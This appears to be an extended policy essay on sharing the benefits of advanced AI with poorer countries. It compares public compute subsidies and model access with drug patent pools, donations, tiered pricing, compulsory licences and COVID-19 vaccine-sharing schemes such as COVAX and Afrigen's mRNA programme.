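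Gigafactories would change this, because their purpose is to train very large models. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips of the same speed could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Job limits would defeat that purpose, so safety would depend on the rules for the models themselves. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group.

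### Who gains from the subsidy

Public computing programs also send public money to the companies that sell chips and cloud services. Even donated computing can benefit the donor. Nvidia's support for the American scheme includes its own cloud platform, software and workshops, and researchers who learn Nvidia's tools may keep buying them. The Indian government is buying computing time five years ahead partly so that suppliers can attract investors, and the EU's gigafactory plan uses public purchases to reduce private investors' risk.

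These sums are trivial for Nvidia. India's whole five-year AI budget is less than 2 per cent of the profit Nvidia made in one quarter of 2026. A five-year government contract could decide whether a smaller local cloud company survives, so the terms matter more to such a company. Competitive bidding keeps the price down, and buying from several chip makers avoids dependence on one. Britain's Zenith, for example, runs on AMD technology, while Isambard-AI uses Nvidia's.

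Governments can also ask for something in return. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that India is set to receive 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in connection with the company's subsidised computing. The stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation. The public would benefit if Sarvam succeeds, but the stake comes from a company that used the chips. The suppliers would give up nothing, although the state is supporting their business too. A government could ask them for free computing hours for universities, or for a share of what they earn by selling spare capacity abroad.

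## What medicines show: donations, prices and patent pools

Drug companies have shared their products with poorer countries for decades, through gifts, discounts and licences with conditions. Their record is a useful guide to what AI companies might do, but patents, which anyone can read, protect most new medicines, while the weights and training methods of the leading AI models are secret.

### What a patent publishes

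To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention clearly enough for a specialist to carry it out, and the patent office publishes the description. In return, the state lets the inventor stop others from making or selling the invention, normally for 20 years from the application. A chemist in Hyderabad can therefore read how to make a new HIV drug years before the patent expires. A licence gives the chemist's employer permission to use knowledge that is already public.

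A trade secret involves no such exchange. The law punishes people who steal the secret or break a promise to keep it, but it doesn't stop others from working it out independently. The protection lasts as long as the secret does. The Chamberlens kept their forceps secret for more than a century.

AI companies also hold patents, but these matter much less than drug patents. Google patented the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, and its researchers described it in a 2017 paper that anyone can read. Companies all over the world now build transformers. Outsiders lack the weights, the data recipe and the staff's know-how, which a patent licence would not provide.

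Patents leave out practical details. In May 2007 Brazil overrode Merck's patent on the HIV drug efavirenz, but the country's state laboratory did not deliver its own version until early 2009. Brazil bought generic copies from India in the meantime. Such a delay is manageable for a pill, but vaccines depend far more on unpublished know-how.

### Inside the Medicines Patent Pool

A patent pool collects licences from patent holders and passes them on to many manufacturers on standard terms. *Embedding a commitment to equitable global access* traces the Medicines Patent Pool to TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1995 agreement on intellectual property, which required member countries to offer patents on medicines. India, the main source of cheap HIV drugs, had to start granting these patents in 2005. Unitaid, a global health agency, founded the Pool in 2010. By the end of 2025 the Pool had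 licensed 44 products from 22 patent holders, according to its *From innovation to access*.

The Pool's contracts for dolutegravir, an HIV drug from ViiV Healthcare, show how much control an owner can keep while others make its product. ViiV licenses its patents to the Pool, which issues sublicences to manufacturers. Under the current licence, the Medicines Patent Pool's *Fourth Amendment and Restatement Agreement* (2025), the Pool must use sublicence wording that ViiV has approved and choose manufacturers able to meet international quality standards. ViiV can also dispute whether the market needs another manufacturer.

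The Medicines Patent Pool's *Licence Agreement* (2025), the standard sublicence, limits sales to a list of countries. Manufacturers pay no royalty in sub-Saharan Africa or in least developed and low-income countries. In the richer countries on the list, they pay 5, 7.5 or 10 per cent of net sales, depending on income per head. They may sell there only to public health services, charities and international programmes, except in Vietnam and the Philippines, where they may also sell privately. *Analysis of ViiV MPP License* (2014) objected that this left ViiV without competition in the more lucrative private market.

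Royalties apply only to dolutegravir's share of a combination pill. If a year's supply cost $37 and dolutegravir accounted for half its value, a 7.5 per cent royalty would be $1.39.

Manufacturers must meet the standards of the World Health Organization (WHO) or a strict national regulator, and they can't sell before approval. They must apply for their first approval within 30 months, which prevents companies from taking a sublicence and leaving it unused.

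Several rules keep the cheap pills out of rich countries. A manufacturer may not sell to a buyer it has reason to suspect will resell them outside the agreed countries in a place where ViiV holds a patent. Its tablets must look different from ViiV's, and ViiV approves their colour and shape.

The manufacturer reports its sales every quarter by product, country, month and buyer. An accountant acting for ViiV or the Pool may examine its records up to twice a year. The Pool checks the royalty calculations for at least a fifth of each quarter's payments and compares annual sales with WHO's forecasts of demand. It must audit a manufacturer when it has good reason to suspect a breach. The Pool has a strong incentive to monitor its manufacturers because it is liable to ViiV for what they do wrong. It can end a sublicence immediately if a manufacturer breaks the resale rules.

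The sublicence covers only patents, not ViiV's manufacturing instructions, so each manufacturer develops its own process at its own expense. A manufacturer that finds a better process must explain it to ViiV and let ViiV use it permanently, free of charge. The arrangement still works because experienced chemists can work out how to make a small molecule such as dolutegravir, and regulators can test whether a copy delivers the same amount of drug into the blood. An AI company that gave permission to use its model but withheld the weights would be offering almost nothing.

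### Dolutegravir from licence to patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved dolutegravir in August 2013, and ViiV signed its licence with the Pool the following March. By September 2016 nine generic companies had sublicences, and two of them applied for WHO's approval that November (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). A generic version became available less than four years after the FDA's approval, according to Managing IP's *Medicines Patent Pool model increases access to medicine with solid business case*. Manufacturers then combined dolutegravir with two older drugs in a single daily tablet. By 2025 a year's supply cost less than $37.

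In that year the Pool's manufacturers supplied 286 million packs of 30 combination tablets to 108 countries, according to the Medicines Patent Pool's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). About a third went to South Africa. Malawi received 6 million packs, enough to treat almost half a million people for a year. The Pool estimates that 26 million people in 129 countries now take treatments based on dolutegravir, out of about 41 million people worldwide with HIV.

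The licence was only part of the reason. Donors, above all the US government and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, paid for many of the pills, and clinics already knew how to run HIV treatment. Burrone, Gotham and colleagues (2019) report in *Patent pooling to increase access to essential medicines* that the number of people on treatment rose from 611,000 in 2000 to 21.7 million in 2017, when generic dolutegravir was just arriving. Most patients would therefore have had some treatment without the licence, which probably brought them a better drug sooner.

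### How much the Pool added

The Pool publishes two sets of figures, and they differ enormously. The table shows the estimates that KPMG (2026) calculated for 2010 to 2025.

| | Everything the Pool's manufacturers supplied | What the Pool's licences added |
|---|---|---|
| Years of treatment for one patient | 168 million | 6.7 million |
| Deaths averted | 2.2 million | 62,000 |
| Years of healthy life saved | 51 million | 1.4 million |
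| HIV treatment failures averted | 21 million | 540,000 |

The larger figures are based on the assumption that the products would not have been available without these manufacturers. The smaller ones come from comparing what happened with a modelled scenario in which the Pool issued no licences and many countries bought the same drugs at higher prices. By that measure, about 4 per cent of the treatment would not have happened without the licences. The licences also saved buyers $2.6 billion.

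The smaller figures are the right ones for judging a benefit-sharing scheme, but they are less certain than the larger ones. The model is the Pool's own, the manufacturers' sales data came through the Pool, and KPMG checked the data for errors but did not audit them. The model projects 170,000 additional deaths averted by 2035, with a range from 42,000 to 360,000. EATG's *New study confirms MPP licences save money and lives* reports an earlier projection that the Pool would save 170,000 lives by 2030.

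Projected savings depend just as much on what would have happened without the licences. Juneja, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Projected savings through public health voluntary licences of HIV drugs*, counted the people with HIV in countries that gained access to a generic through the Pool. They multiplied that number by the gap between the generic price and the original maker's discounted price, for as long as the patent lasted. They projected savings of $2.3 billion by 2028, or $43 for every dollar spent on the Pool. But without a licence, a country might have overridden the patent or gone without the drug instead of paying the discounted price.

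Galasso and Schankerman (2024), in *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries*, analysed licensing and sales data for HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis drugs. When a patent entered the Medicines Patent Pool, licensing rose immediately and substantially, but launches and sales rose much less. They attribute the difference to the way the Pool bundles countries together. A company that wants to sell in South Africa gets permission for dozens of other countries in the same contract, but it doesn't have to launch in all of them. Registering a drug in a small country costs money and may bring in few orders. The number of countries in a licence is therefore a poor guide to how many patients will get the drug, just as the number of countries where a chatbot is available is a poor guide to how many people use it.

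In The Conversation's *Pharma's expensive gaming of the drug patent system is successfully countered*, the economist Lucy Xiaolu Wang reports that the Pool expanded access to generic HIV drugs without weakening the incentive to innovate. Her findings draw on data from licensing contracts and public procurement. Companies in the Pool gave up little, since most of their profits came from rich countries that the licences did not cover.

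### Giving the drug away

The best-known drug donation began in 1987, when Merck promised to give ivermectin free to everyone who needed it for river blindness, for as long as they needed it. Blackflies that breed near fast rivers, mostly in Africa, spread the worm that causes the disease. Merck already sold ivermectin very profitably for livestock, but people with river blindness could not afford it.

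Merck's open-ended promise to donate ivermectin mattered because the drug kills the worm's young but not the adults, which can live for more than ten years. People in affected villages have to take it every year or so until the adults die out. Merck has kept supplying it for almost four decades and has extended the donation to a second disease, lymphatic filariasis. Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Guatemala and Niger have eliminated river blindness.

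A free hosted chatbot is more like this arrangement than like the Pool, because recipients get the finished product and the maker keeps control of production. But AI lacks several conditions that made Merck's gift easy to sustain. One or two doses a year cost very little, while every chatbot answer uses computing power. Merck had no human market for river blindness to lose, while AI companies hope that today's free users will pay later, as with the free year of ChatGPT Go in India. Other manufacturers can make ivermectin if Merck ever stops, since its patents ran out in the 1990s, but nobody else could keep a withdrawn chatbot running.

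### Selling it for less

A company can also charge poorer countries less, which economists call tiered pricing. The company keeps its production, patents and customers, and decides which countries count as poor. In 2000, a year's combination treatment for HIV cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. The large drug companies offered African governments discounts, negotiated country by country. In February 2001, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, a year's treatment with a three-drug combination for $350. This was well below the discounted prices, and the large companies cut their prices further.

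Tiered prices tend to work worst for middle-income countries, because sellers expect them to pay closer to the full price. Colombia was not on the Pool's list for dolutegravir, and before 2024 it paid more than $1,000 a year per patient for ViiV's version, when generics cost less than $50.

AI companies have only begun to price by country, and competition could push them to do more of it. Companies that host open-weight models could play Cipla's role by undercutting a provider's discounted subscription.

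### Lenacapavir: a company chooses its own licensees

A patent holder can also license manufacturers directly. Gilead Sciences did this with lenacapavir, an injection that almost completely prevents HIV infection and lasts six months. In October 2024, before any regulator had approved the drug for prevention, Gilead gave six generic manufacturers royalty-free licences to supply 120 low- and middle-income countries.

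Gilead drew up the list of countries itself and left out Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, although people in all four had taken part in the trials that showed the drug worked. These countries struggle with Gilead's prices but are rich enough to be worth keeping as customers.

Where the licences apply, the drug is expected to cost $40 a year. The American list price is $28,218, about 700 times as much, according to AsiaOne's *Approval of a cheap version of HIV-prevention shot lenacapavir raises hopes* (2026). The $40 price depended on outside support as well as the licences. Health Policy Watch's *Support for Indian Manufacturers to Produce Cheap Generics of HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug* describes how the Gates Foundation gave the manufacturer Hetero upfront funding and guaranteed to buy a certain volume. Unitaid and its partners gave another manufacturer, Dr. Reddy's, financial, technical and regulatory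 support, according to the same article.

Generic lenacapavir arrived much faster than generic dolutegravir. Unitaid's *U.S. FDA approves first generic injectable lenacapavir for HIV prevention* (2026) reports that the FDA approved Dr. Reddy's version 16 months after approving the original. The first shipment reached Zambia in November 2026, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). Uganda expected its own within days, and Zimbabwe's is due in early 2027. Supplying the 20 million people who need preventive medicine would cost about $800 million a year at $40 per person, and nobody has yet promised that much.

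There is also a gap in the supply of lenacapavir. Everyone who starts the drug must take four tablets over the first two days. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026), from a campaign for cheaper drugs, reports that one licensed manufacturer does not plan to make the tablets and that another is months away from applying for approval. The tablets earn little because each patient needs them only once. When campaigners raised the problem, Gilead replied that supply was now its licensees' responsibility. Donors had already negotiated a maximum price of $17 for the tablets, but that does not oblige anyone to make them. The campaign concludes that licensing a drug is not enough to ensure access to it.

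Cabotegravir, an older long-acting injection from ViiV, shows how slowly generics can become available when a product is hard to copy. ViiV licensed it to generic manufacturers through the Medicines Patent Pool in July 2022 and also gives them technical support. More than four years later, many countries still have little of the generic version.

All these licences depend on patent holders being willing to grant them. *TRIPS to Where* cites an estimate that drug companies' access plans for poorer countries cover fewer than half of patented essential medicines. The estimate comes from an index that ranks the companies on access.

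### The threat of a compulsory licence

TRIPS lets a government issue a compulsory licence, which authorises someone else to make a patented product without the patent holder's consent. The government normally has to ask the patent holder for a licence on reasonable terms first, but it can skip this step in an emergency or for public, non-commercial use. It must pay the patent holder adequate compensation, and the copies must mainly supply its own market. WTO members later allowed exports to countries that can't make their own medicines, but the procedure is so cumbersome that only Rwanda is known to have received drugs through it.

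The threat of a compulsory licence can be enough to lower a drug's price. In 2001 Brazil announced that it would override Roche's patent on the HIV drug nelfinavir, and Roche cut the price by 40 per cent. In 2007 Merck offered Brazil 30 per cent off efavirenz. The government refused, issued a compulsory licence and bought Indian copies for less than half of Merck's discounted price.

A company threatened with a compulsory licence is often better off granting a voluntary one. The company can then negotiate the list of countries, the quality rules and the limits on resale, and it looks generous. Under a compulsory licence, the government sets most of the terms, and other countries may follow with their own. *TRIPS to Where* links the spread of voluntary licences to sustained public pressure on companies. Nobody can say how many voluntary licences the threat produced, because companies rarely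 admit that it influenced them, and concern for their reputations could also explain their decisions.

Countries that override drug patents can face retaliation. When Thailand overrode several in 2006 and 2007, the drug company Abbott withdrew its applications to sell new medicines there, and the US government put Thailand on a list of countries whose patent protection it considered poor. But Abbott also cut the price of its main HIV drug in more than 40 countries in 2007.

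The Pool's contracts let a manufacturer with a dolutegravir sublicence supply a country outside the agreed list if that country has issued a compulsory licence that covers the sale. Colombia overrode ViiV's patent with such a licence in April 2024, so it could buy from factories already making the drug for millions of people.

### Why the threat fails against secret weights

If Brazil issued a compulsory licence for a leading American AI model, Brazilian companies could lawfully copy the model, but they would have no access to the file, which is kept secret on someone else's computers. A compulsory licence only removes the legal barrier to a manufacturer's use of published knowledge.

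Brazil could instead pass a law requiring the company to hand over the weights as a condition of doing business there. Drug regulators already require companies to disclose secret information, including how they make their products, before approving a medicine. But the regulators keep it confidential, so the company loses nothing by supplying it. An AI company that gave up its weights could lose its whole business, so it would probably leave Brazil. The European Union has more bargaining power because it is a much larger market, but a company there would still compare the lost sales with the value of its main asset.

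The United States and China could seize model weights, because the leading companies keep them within reach of American or Chinese police and courts. Neither government has an interest in passing them to poorer countries, and China's draft export rules would make such transfers harder.

A country without this power can still switch to an open-weight model if a provider charges too much, so open models do some of what compulsory licences do for medicines. Open models have trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, while patients in Kenya waited years for generic dolutegravir. But no treaty gives a government the right to insist that developers keep publishing their weights.

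A pool for AI models could in principle license weights to a few approved hosting companies in poorer regions, with rules on price, safety and resale. Amazon already runs Anthropic's Claude models on its own cloud service under a similar commercial arrangement. But the Pool's safeguards would be much harder to reproduce for AI. If a trader diverts a shipment of dolutegravir to Germany, ViiV loses those sales, and the Pool can end the licence of the manufacturer that supplied it. Ending a hosting company's licence would not recover weights that someone had copied.

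## What vaccines show: doses without the know-how

A vaccine is more like an AI model than a pill is, because even a skilled chemist can learn little about how a vaccine was made by studying a vial of it. In 2021, a few companies could make the COVID-19 vaccines that almost every country wanted at the same time.

### Why a free patent was not enough

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus that the immune system can learn from. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents while the pandemic lasted. Other companies could copy the vaccine without fear of a lawsuit from Moderna, but none brought a copy to market.

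*Compulsory licensing of trade secrets* (Gurgula and Hull, 2021) describes how mRNA vaccines are made. The factory grows bacteria to produce a DNA template, and enzymes in a tank copy the template into mRNA. It also makes lipids, fatty molecules with a positive charge. The hardest step is mixing the mRNA and lipids into tiny particles that all hold mRNA in the same way, which requires a special device and exact control of flow, concentration and temperature. Workers then fill the vials and ship them, in Pfizer's case at very low temperatures.

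Patents can cover a vaccine's formula, but companies keep much of the manufacturing process as trade secrets, and some of it exists only in their engineers' experience. A patent holder doesn't have to reveal any of this, even under a compulsory patent licence. Gurgula and Hull therefore propose compulsory licences for trade secrets too. A government could use one to demand documents, but it would struggle to make unwilling engineers teach a competitor well.

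A copied vaccine also needs its own trials. Blood tests are enough for a generic pill, but for a vaccine from a different factory, regulators want to see how volunteers' immune systems respond.

Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, "didn't lose a minute of sleep" when the US government backed a waiver of vaccine patents in May 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review. S&P Global reports that Bancel listed what a copier would still have to do, including buying the machines, inventing a process and running a clinical trial. He said a copier couldn't hire experienced staff because "those people don't exist". Bancel had an interest in discouraging competitors, but Moderna's promise not to enforce its patents cost it little while nobody else could make the vaccine. Moderna later pledged never to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents against companies supplying low- and middle-income countries,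 but that pledge does not cover mRNA vaccines for other diseases, such as tuberculosis.

### COVAX by the numbers

Most countries could only wait for doses. In 2020 WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations set up COVAX to make access fairer. COVAX would sign advance contracts with manufacturers on behalf of 177 countries, and donors would pay for 92 poorer ones. It aimed to supply enough vaccine for at least a fifth of the people in each country. The table combines delivery figures from *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* (de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, 2022) with a forecast from Gavi (2021).

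| COVAX in 2021 | Doses |
|---|---|
| Original target for the year | 2 billion |
| Forecast in September | 1.425 billion |
| Delivered by the end of December | 910 million |
| Delivered to the 92 poorer countries | 819 million |
| Donated by governments (part of the 910 million) | 543 million |

The poorer countries received about one dose from COVAX for every five people. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* gives a slightly higher total of 957 million doses delivered, still less than half the target.

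Rich countries got vaccines first. Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December 2020, and COVAX's first shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021. By the end of 2021, 76 to 78 per cent of people in high- and upper-middle-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with 8.5 per cent in low-income countries. Low-income countries had received 73 million of the 9.72 billion doses used worldwide, less than 1 per cent.

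One cause was that rich governments had ordered vaccines while the trials were still running. *More Pain, More Gain!* counts at least 45 of these advance purchase agreements, including nine each for the United States and Britain and eight for Canada. Brazil, Mexico and Turkey signed a few too. COVAX first had to recruit members and raise money, and by the time it could place large orders, wealthy countries had bought much of the early supply.

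COVAX's early deals also varied greatly in how binding they were. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* lists an advance purchase agreement with AstraZeneca for 170 million doses, a memorandum of understanding with Johnson & Johnson for 500 million and a "statement of intent" with Sanofi and GSK for 200 million. European regulators did not approve the Sanofi vaccine until November 2022. Even a firm order was of limited use if other buyers were ahead of COVAX. In September 2021 COVAX's leaders were still asking manufacturers to honour their commitments and rich countries with high vaccination rates to give up their places in the queue.

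COVAX increasingly relied on doses that rich countries had bought and did not need. By the end of 2021 the United States had delivered 43 per cent of the doses it had pledged, France 37 per cent, Canada 31 per cent and Britain 22 per cent. Only Belgium, Denmark and Sweden had delivered all they had pledged. More than half of the donations to COVAX arrived in the last six weeks of the year. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that two-thirds of donated doses had less than three months left before they expired. Late deliveries and short shelf lives made it very hard for health ministries to plan vaccination campaigns.

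Donors also sent 30 per cent of all donated doses directly to countries of their choice, bypassing COVAX. China and India gave heavily to Myanmar and Bangladesh, and Portugal sent about a third of its donations to former colonies. By the time COVAX closed in 2023, it had delivered almost two billion doses to 146 countries, according to Itad, a consultancy that evaluated it. It roughly reached its 2021 target, but two years late, after much of the danger had passed.

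### AstraZeneca teaches the Serum Institute

AstraZeneca, which produced a vaccine designed at Oxford University, did share its method. In June 2020 it licensed the Serum Institute of India to make a billion doses for low- and middle-income countries. Serum, already the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses, received the cells in which the vaccine grows and the instructions for making it. India authorised Serum's version in January 2021, and by late November Serum had made 1.25 billion doses. The transfer was easier than an mRNA transfer would have been, because Serum's staff had long experience of growing vaccines in cells.

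COVAX had ordered 200 million doses from Serum, with options on up to 900 million more, and expected 90 million doses in March and April 2021. The Indian government stopped exports in late March as infections surged, and Serum did not resume shipments to COVAX until late November. Health Policy Watch calls the ban the most serious of the supply problems that forced COVAX to cut its 2021 target to 930 million doses. AstraZeneca's know-how had reached a middle-income country, but countries without a factory still depended on a foreign government to allow exports.

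### A technology pool and a patent waiver

In May 2020 WHO and Costa Rica opened the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP). They asked companies to contribute patents, data and know-how, which the pool would license to manufacturers, much as the Medicines Patent Pool does with drug patents. The big vaccine companies never joined. Gurgula and Hull think a voluntary pool is badly suited to trade secrets, because an owner who discloses a secret risks losing it.

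The pool received nothing until November 2021, when Spain's National Research Council offered an antibody test. The South African company Biotech Africa later agreed to make it (Health Policy Watch, *Spanish COVID-19 Antibody Test to be Manufactured by Biotech Africa*, 2022). In May 2022 the US National Institutes of Health contributed 11 technologies, including the stabilised spike protein used in existing vaccines (Medicines Patent Pool, 2022).

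In August 2023, three months after WHO declared the global emergency over, Medigen of Taiwan became the first private manufacturer to join WHO's COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (Medical Xpress, 2023). Medigen shared a vaccine and agreed to give licensees all the necessary know-how and materials (Medicines Patent Pool, 2023). The pool's contracts could therefore transfer know-how, but the companies whose vaccines most countries were waiting for did not sign any. WHO planned a successor, the Health Technology Access Pool, for 2024 (*Public health round-up*).

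In October 2020, India and South Africa instead asked the World Trade Organization to suspend parts of its TRIPS agreement for COVID-19 products. Their proposal covered undisclosed information as well as patents. The European Union, Britain, Norway and Switzerland objected that countries could already issue compulsory licences.

The members agreed on a much narrower waiver in June 2022, 20 months after the request. For five years, a developing country may let its manufacturers use patents on COVID-19 vaccines without the owner's consent and export as much of the output as they like. The waiver does not require any company to reveal its trade secrets. No country is known to have used it. By June 2022 vaccines were plentiful, and Serum had already stopped making its COVID-19 vaccine for lack of orders.

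### A vaccine from scratch in Cape Town

In June 2021 WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, to make an mRNA vaccine and teach the method to manufacturers in other low- and middle-income countries. *'Our project, your problem?'* (Herder and Benavides, 2024) draws on interviews with 35 people about the programme. Afrigen had budgeted on the assumption that an established mRNA company would teach it the method, but Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna and CureVac were not interested, and Afrigen's chief executive, Petro Terblanche, recalled that they "didn't even want to talk."

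Afrigen therefore started from public information. A laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) designed the DNA template, and The Express Tribune's *In world first, South Africa's Afrigen makes mRNA Covid vaccine* reports that the company worked from Moderna's data. Afrigen bought a mixing machine from a Canadian company that also sold a ready-made blend of lipids. It had a vaccine candidate within six months. From March 2022 the US National Institutes of Health also shared knowledge and trained Afrigen's scientists. Bancel had underestimated how quickly newcomers could learn to make mRNA.

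Turning the candidate into a product has taken much longer. In April 2025 the Medicines Patent Pool (2025) reported a strong immune response in animals and no toxic effects. In May 2026, almost five years after WHO chose Afrigen, South Africa's regulator certified the company to make doses for early human trials, according to *‘Failure was Never an Option’* (Cullinan, 2026). Moderna took 11 months to get from the virus's genome to an authorised vaccine, but it had already worked on mRNA for a decade and received about $1 billion from the US government for development. When Herder and Benavides wrote, donors had committed $117 million to the whole South African programme and delivered $89 million of it.

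Afrigen's knowledge has spread, though. Its 15 partners, in countries such as Bangladesh, Brazil and Nigeria, are working on products for diseases from dengue to cancer. Most have royalty-free licences for low- and middle-income countries and must let the programme share their own inventions. The contracts cap prices at production cost plus 20 per cent, but only for products aimed at an international health emergency. Herder and Benavides doubt this is enough to make the vaccines affordable, because the programme otherwise relies on competition between manufacturers.

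The partners now need buyers. Cullinan reports that their products will probably cost more than those of the large companies. Only about 1 per cent of the vaccines used in Africa are made there, according to Wits University's *mRNA vaccine technology is key to Africa’s public health independence*. Charles de Koning, a chemist at Wits, warns that factories and scientific teams cannot survive indefinitely "without viable products and reliable demand".

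### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

For influenza, WHO already had a stronger arrangement than COVAX. Flu vaccine makers need samples of new viruses, which countries send to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples after an Australian company used an Indonesian sample to develop a vaccine that Indonesia did not expect to afford. During the 2009 flu pandemic, rich countries bought most of the vaccine. WHO gathered 78 million donated doses for 77 countries, but they did not start to arrive until 2010.

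Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's members adopted in 2011, a manufacturer that wants virus samples from WHO's influenza network must sign a contract with WHO. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list. A vaccine maker can donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at an affordable price, and there are similar options for antiviral drugs. Manufacturers can also license their technology and know-how to manufacturers in developing countries, but most have promised products instead. Companies that use the network together pay about $28 million a year towards its costs and countries' pandemic preparations.

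Each company signs before anyone knows which virus will cause the next pandemic or which countries will most need doses. There has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether governments would allow the promised doses to be exported.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025 and WHO describes as legally binding, would extend this exchange to other diseases. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produce them. At least half would be donated, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. In 2021, 20 per cent of the 9.25 billion vaccine doses given worldwide would have been 1.85 billion, about twice what COVAX delivered that year. WHO would also have received them throughout the year, instead of mostly after rich countries had finished.

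Countries cannot sign the agreement until WHO's assembly adopts an annex with the detailed rules, and that annex is unfinished. In May 2026 the assembly gave the negotiators another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In July the African countries and the European Union proposed rival systems. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on where laboratories would keep samples and genetic data and on when a company would have to start sharing benefits.

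The negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, leaving WHO to negotiate the rest with each company. More than 80 countries had proposed draft contracts by December 2025, and developing countries pressed for binding contracts again in September 2026 (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). That month, negotiators had not yet decided whether the annex would cover influenza, which has its own framework (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After another round in November, the members aimed to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

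James Love, of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, doubts that access to samples gives WHO much bargaining power, because companies can often get a pathogen from another source and it may be impractical to trace who used which sample or genetic sequence (Love 2026, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*). Moderna, for example, designed its COVID-19 vaccine from a genome that Chinese scientists had posted online in January 2020. Love would instead impose the duty to share when a government authorises a product or allows its sale, since companies need that permission. His proposal depends on the governments with the largest markets, and the United States, home of Moderna and Pfizer, left WHO in January 2026.

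### Waiting in line for AI

Countries that can't build advanced AI could face a similar queue. Hosted models run on scarce chips, and a provider that runs short of computing power can serve its best-paying customers first and cut the free allowance. The provider's government could also claim the capacity, as India did with Serum's vaccines. A school can usually wait six months for a better tutoring program, but a hospital that needs a model to find weaknesses in its software before attackers do can't safely wait, just as a country can't safely wait for vaccine while infections rise.

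Recipients would therefore benefit from signing contracts while companies are still competing for goodwill and customers. COVAX's deals show that a contract also needs to specify the recipient's place in the queue. An AI company could copy the influenza framework and reserve a fixed share of its computing power for clinics and schools in poor countries, regardless of demand from paying customers. One per cent of Anthropic's $70.7 billion of spending commitments for the year after September 2026 would cover hosted access for about 3.7 million health workers at $190 each.

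The exchange behind the influenza framework is harder to reproduce with AI. Flu vaccine makers need fresh virus samples every year, but an AI company can train a strong model without anything from Malawi or Laos. It may want recordings in their languages or contracts with their governments, but probably not enough to give up much in return. Love's idea of setting conditions at the point of sale would suit AI better, but only for countries, or groups of countries, whose markets are too valuable for the company to leave.

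Afrigen's experience is encouraging for teams trying to build AI with public computing power and published methods, because Afrigen quickly made a working vaccine candidate without help from the leading companies. It then faced years of testing and uncertain demand, and it had no equivalent of South Korea's quota for domestic AI models to guarantee buyers.

### Where vaccines and AI differ

Hosted AI needs no factory, freezer or trained nurse in the country that receives it, and unlike a vaccine dose, it cannot arrive close to its expiry date. A provider can open its service to a new country in hours, and the same data centre can serve users in Malawi and Britain at the same time. The provider can also use chips that would otherwise sit idle while its main customers sleep. A company that wants to share its AI can reach people who are already online much faster than COVAX could deliver vaccines.

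A provider of hosted AI can also withdraw the benefit much faster than a vaccine supplier can. India's export ban held up the next shipment, but it did not affect the doses that people in Ghana had already received. A clinic that loses its hosted model loses the benefit the same day. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy from its email and other online services because of European sanctions, and restored them about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court. Few clinics could afford to sue. A promise of hosted AI has to be kept for as long as anyone relies on it, unlike a promise of vaccine, which is largely fulfilled once people have had their doses.

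Vaccine makers can also use foreign factories without sharing the method. Pfizer was willing to have Bio-Manguinhos, Brazil's state-owned vaccine maker, fill vials with vaccine made elsewhere, a former manager there told Herder and Benavides. Bio-Manguinhos refused because Brazil wanted to be able to make the whole product itself. AI companies can offer something similar by letting local firms build apps on a hosted model. But to run the model on a partner's computers, so that a foreign government can't switch it off, the company has to hand over the weights. Unlike a factory that fills vials, which can't make more vaccine from them, a partner with the weights can make as many copies of the model as it likes.

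## Who can check that the benefits arrive

In 2021, anyone could work out how far COVAX's vaccine deliveries had fallen short, because manufacturers, airlines, customs offices and clinics all kept their own records of the doses. Hosted AI leaves far fewer records. Often only the provider has a complete account of who used a model and how much, so outsiders would struggle to test a provider's claim that it had served a million clinics.

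Suppose a company promises free chatbot subscriptions to a million health workers in low-income countries once its annual profits pass $50 billion. Someone checking the promise has to find out whether profits passed that threshold (the trigger), whether the company opened the accounts with the model it promised (delivery), and whether health workers, rather than people who had bought the logins, used them (receipt). They also have to find out how much the subscriptions added (additionality), which could be little if most health workers already used the free version.

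| Arrangement | Check | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit pledge | Trigger | Audited profits, gross world product | Company, statistical agencies | Anyone, if the company is listed |
| | Delivery | Payment records | Company, distributor | Both, and their auditors |
| | Receipt | Grant records | Distributor, recipients | Depends on the distributor's legal form |
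| | Additionality | Earlier giving, giving by similar companies | Companies | Partly public |
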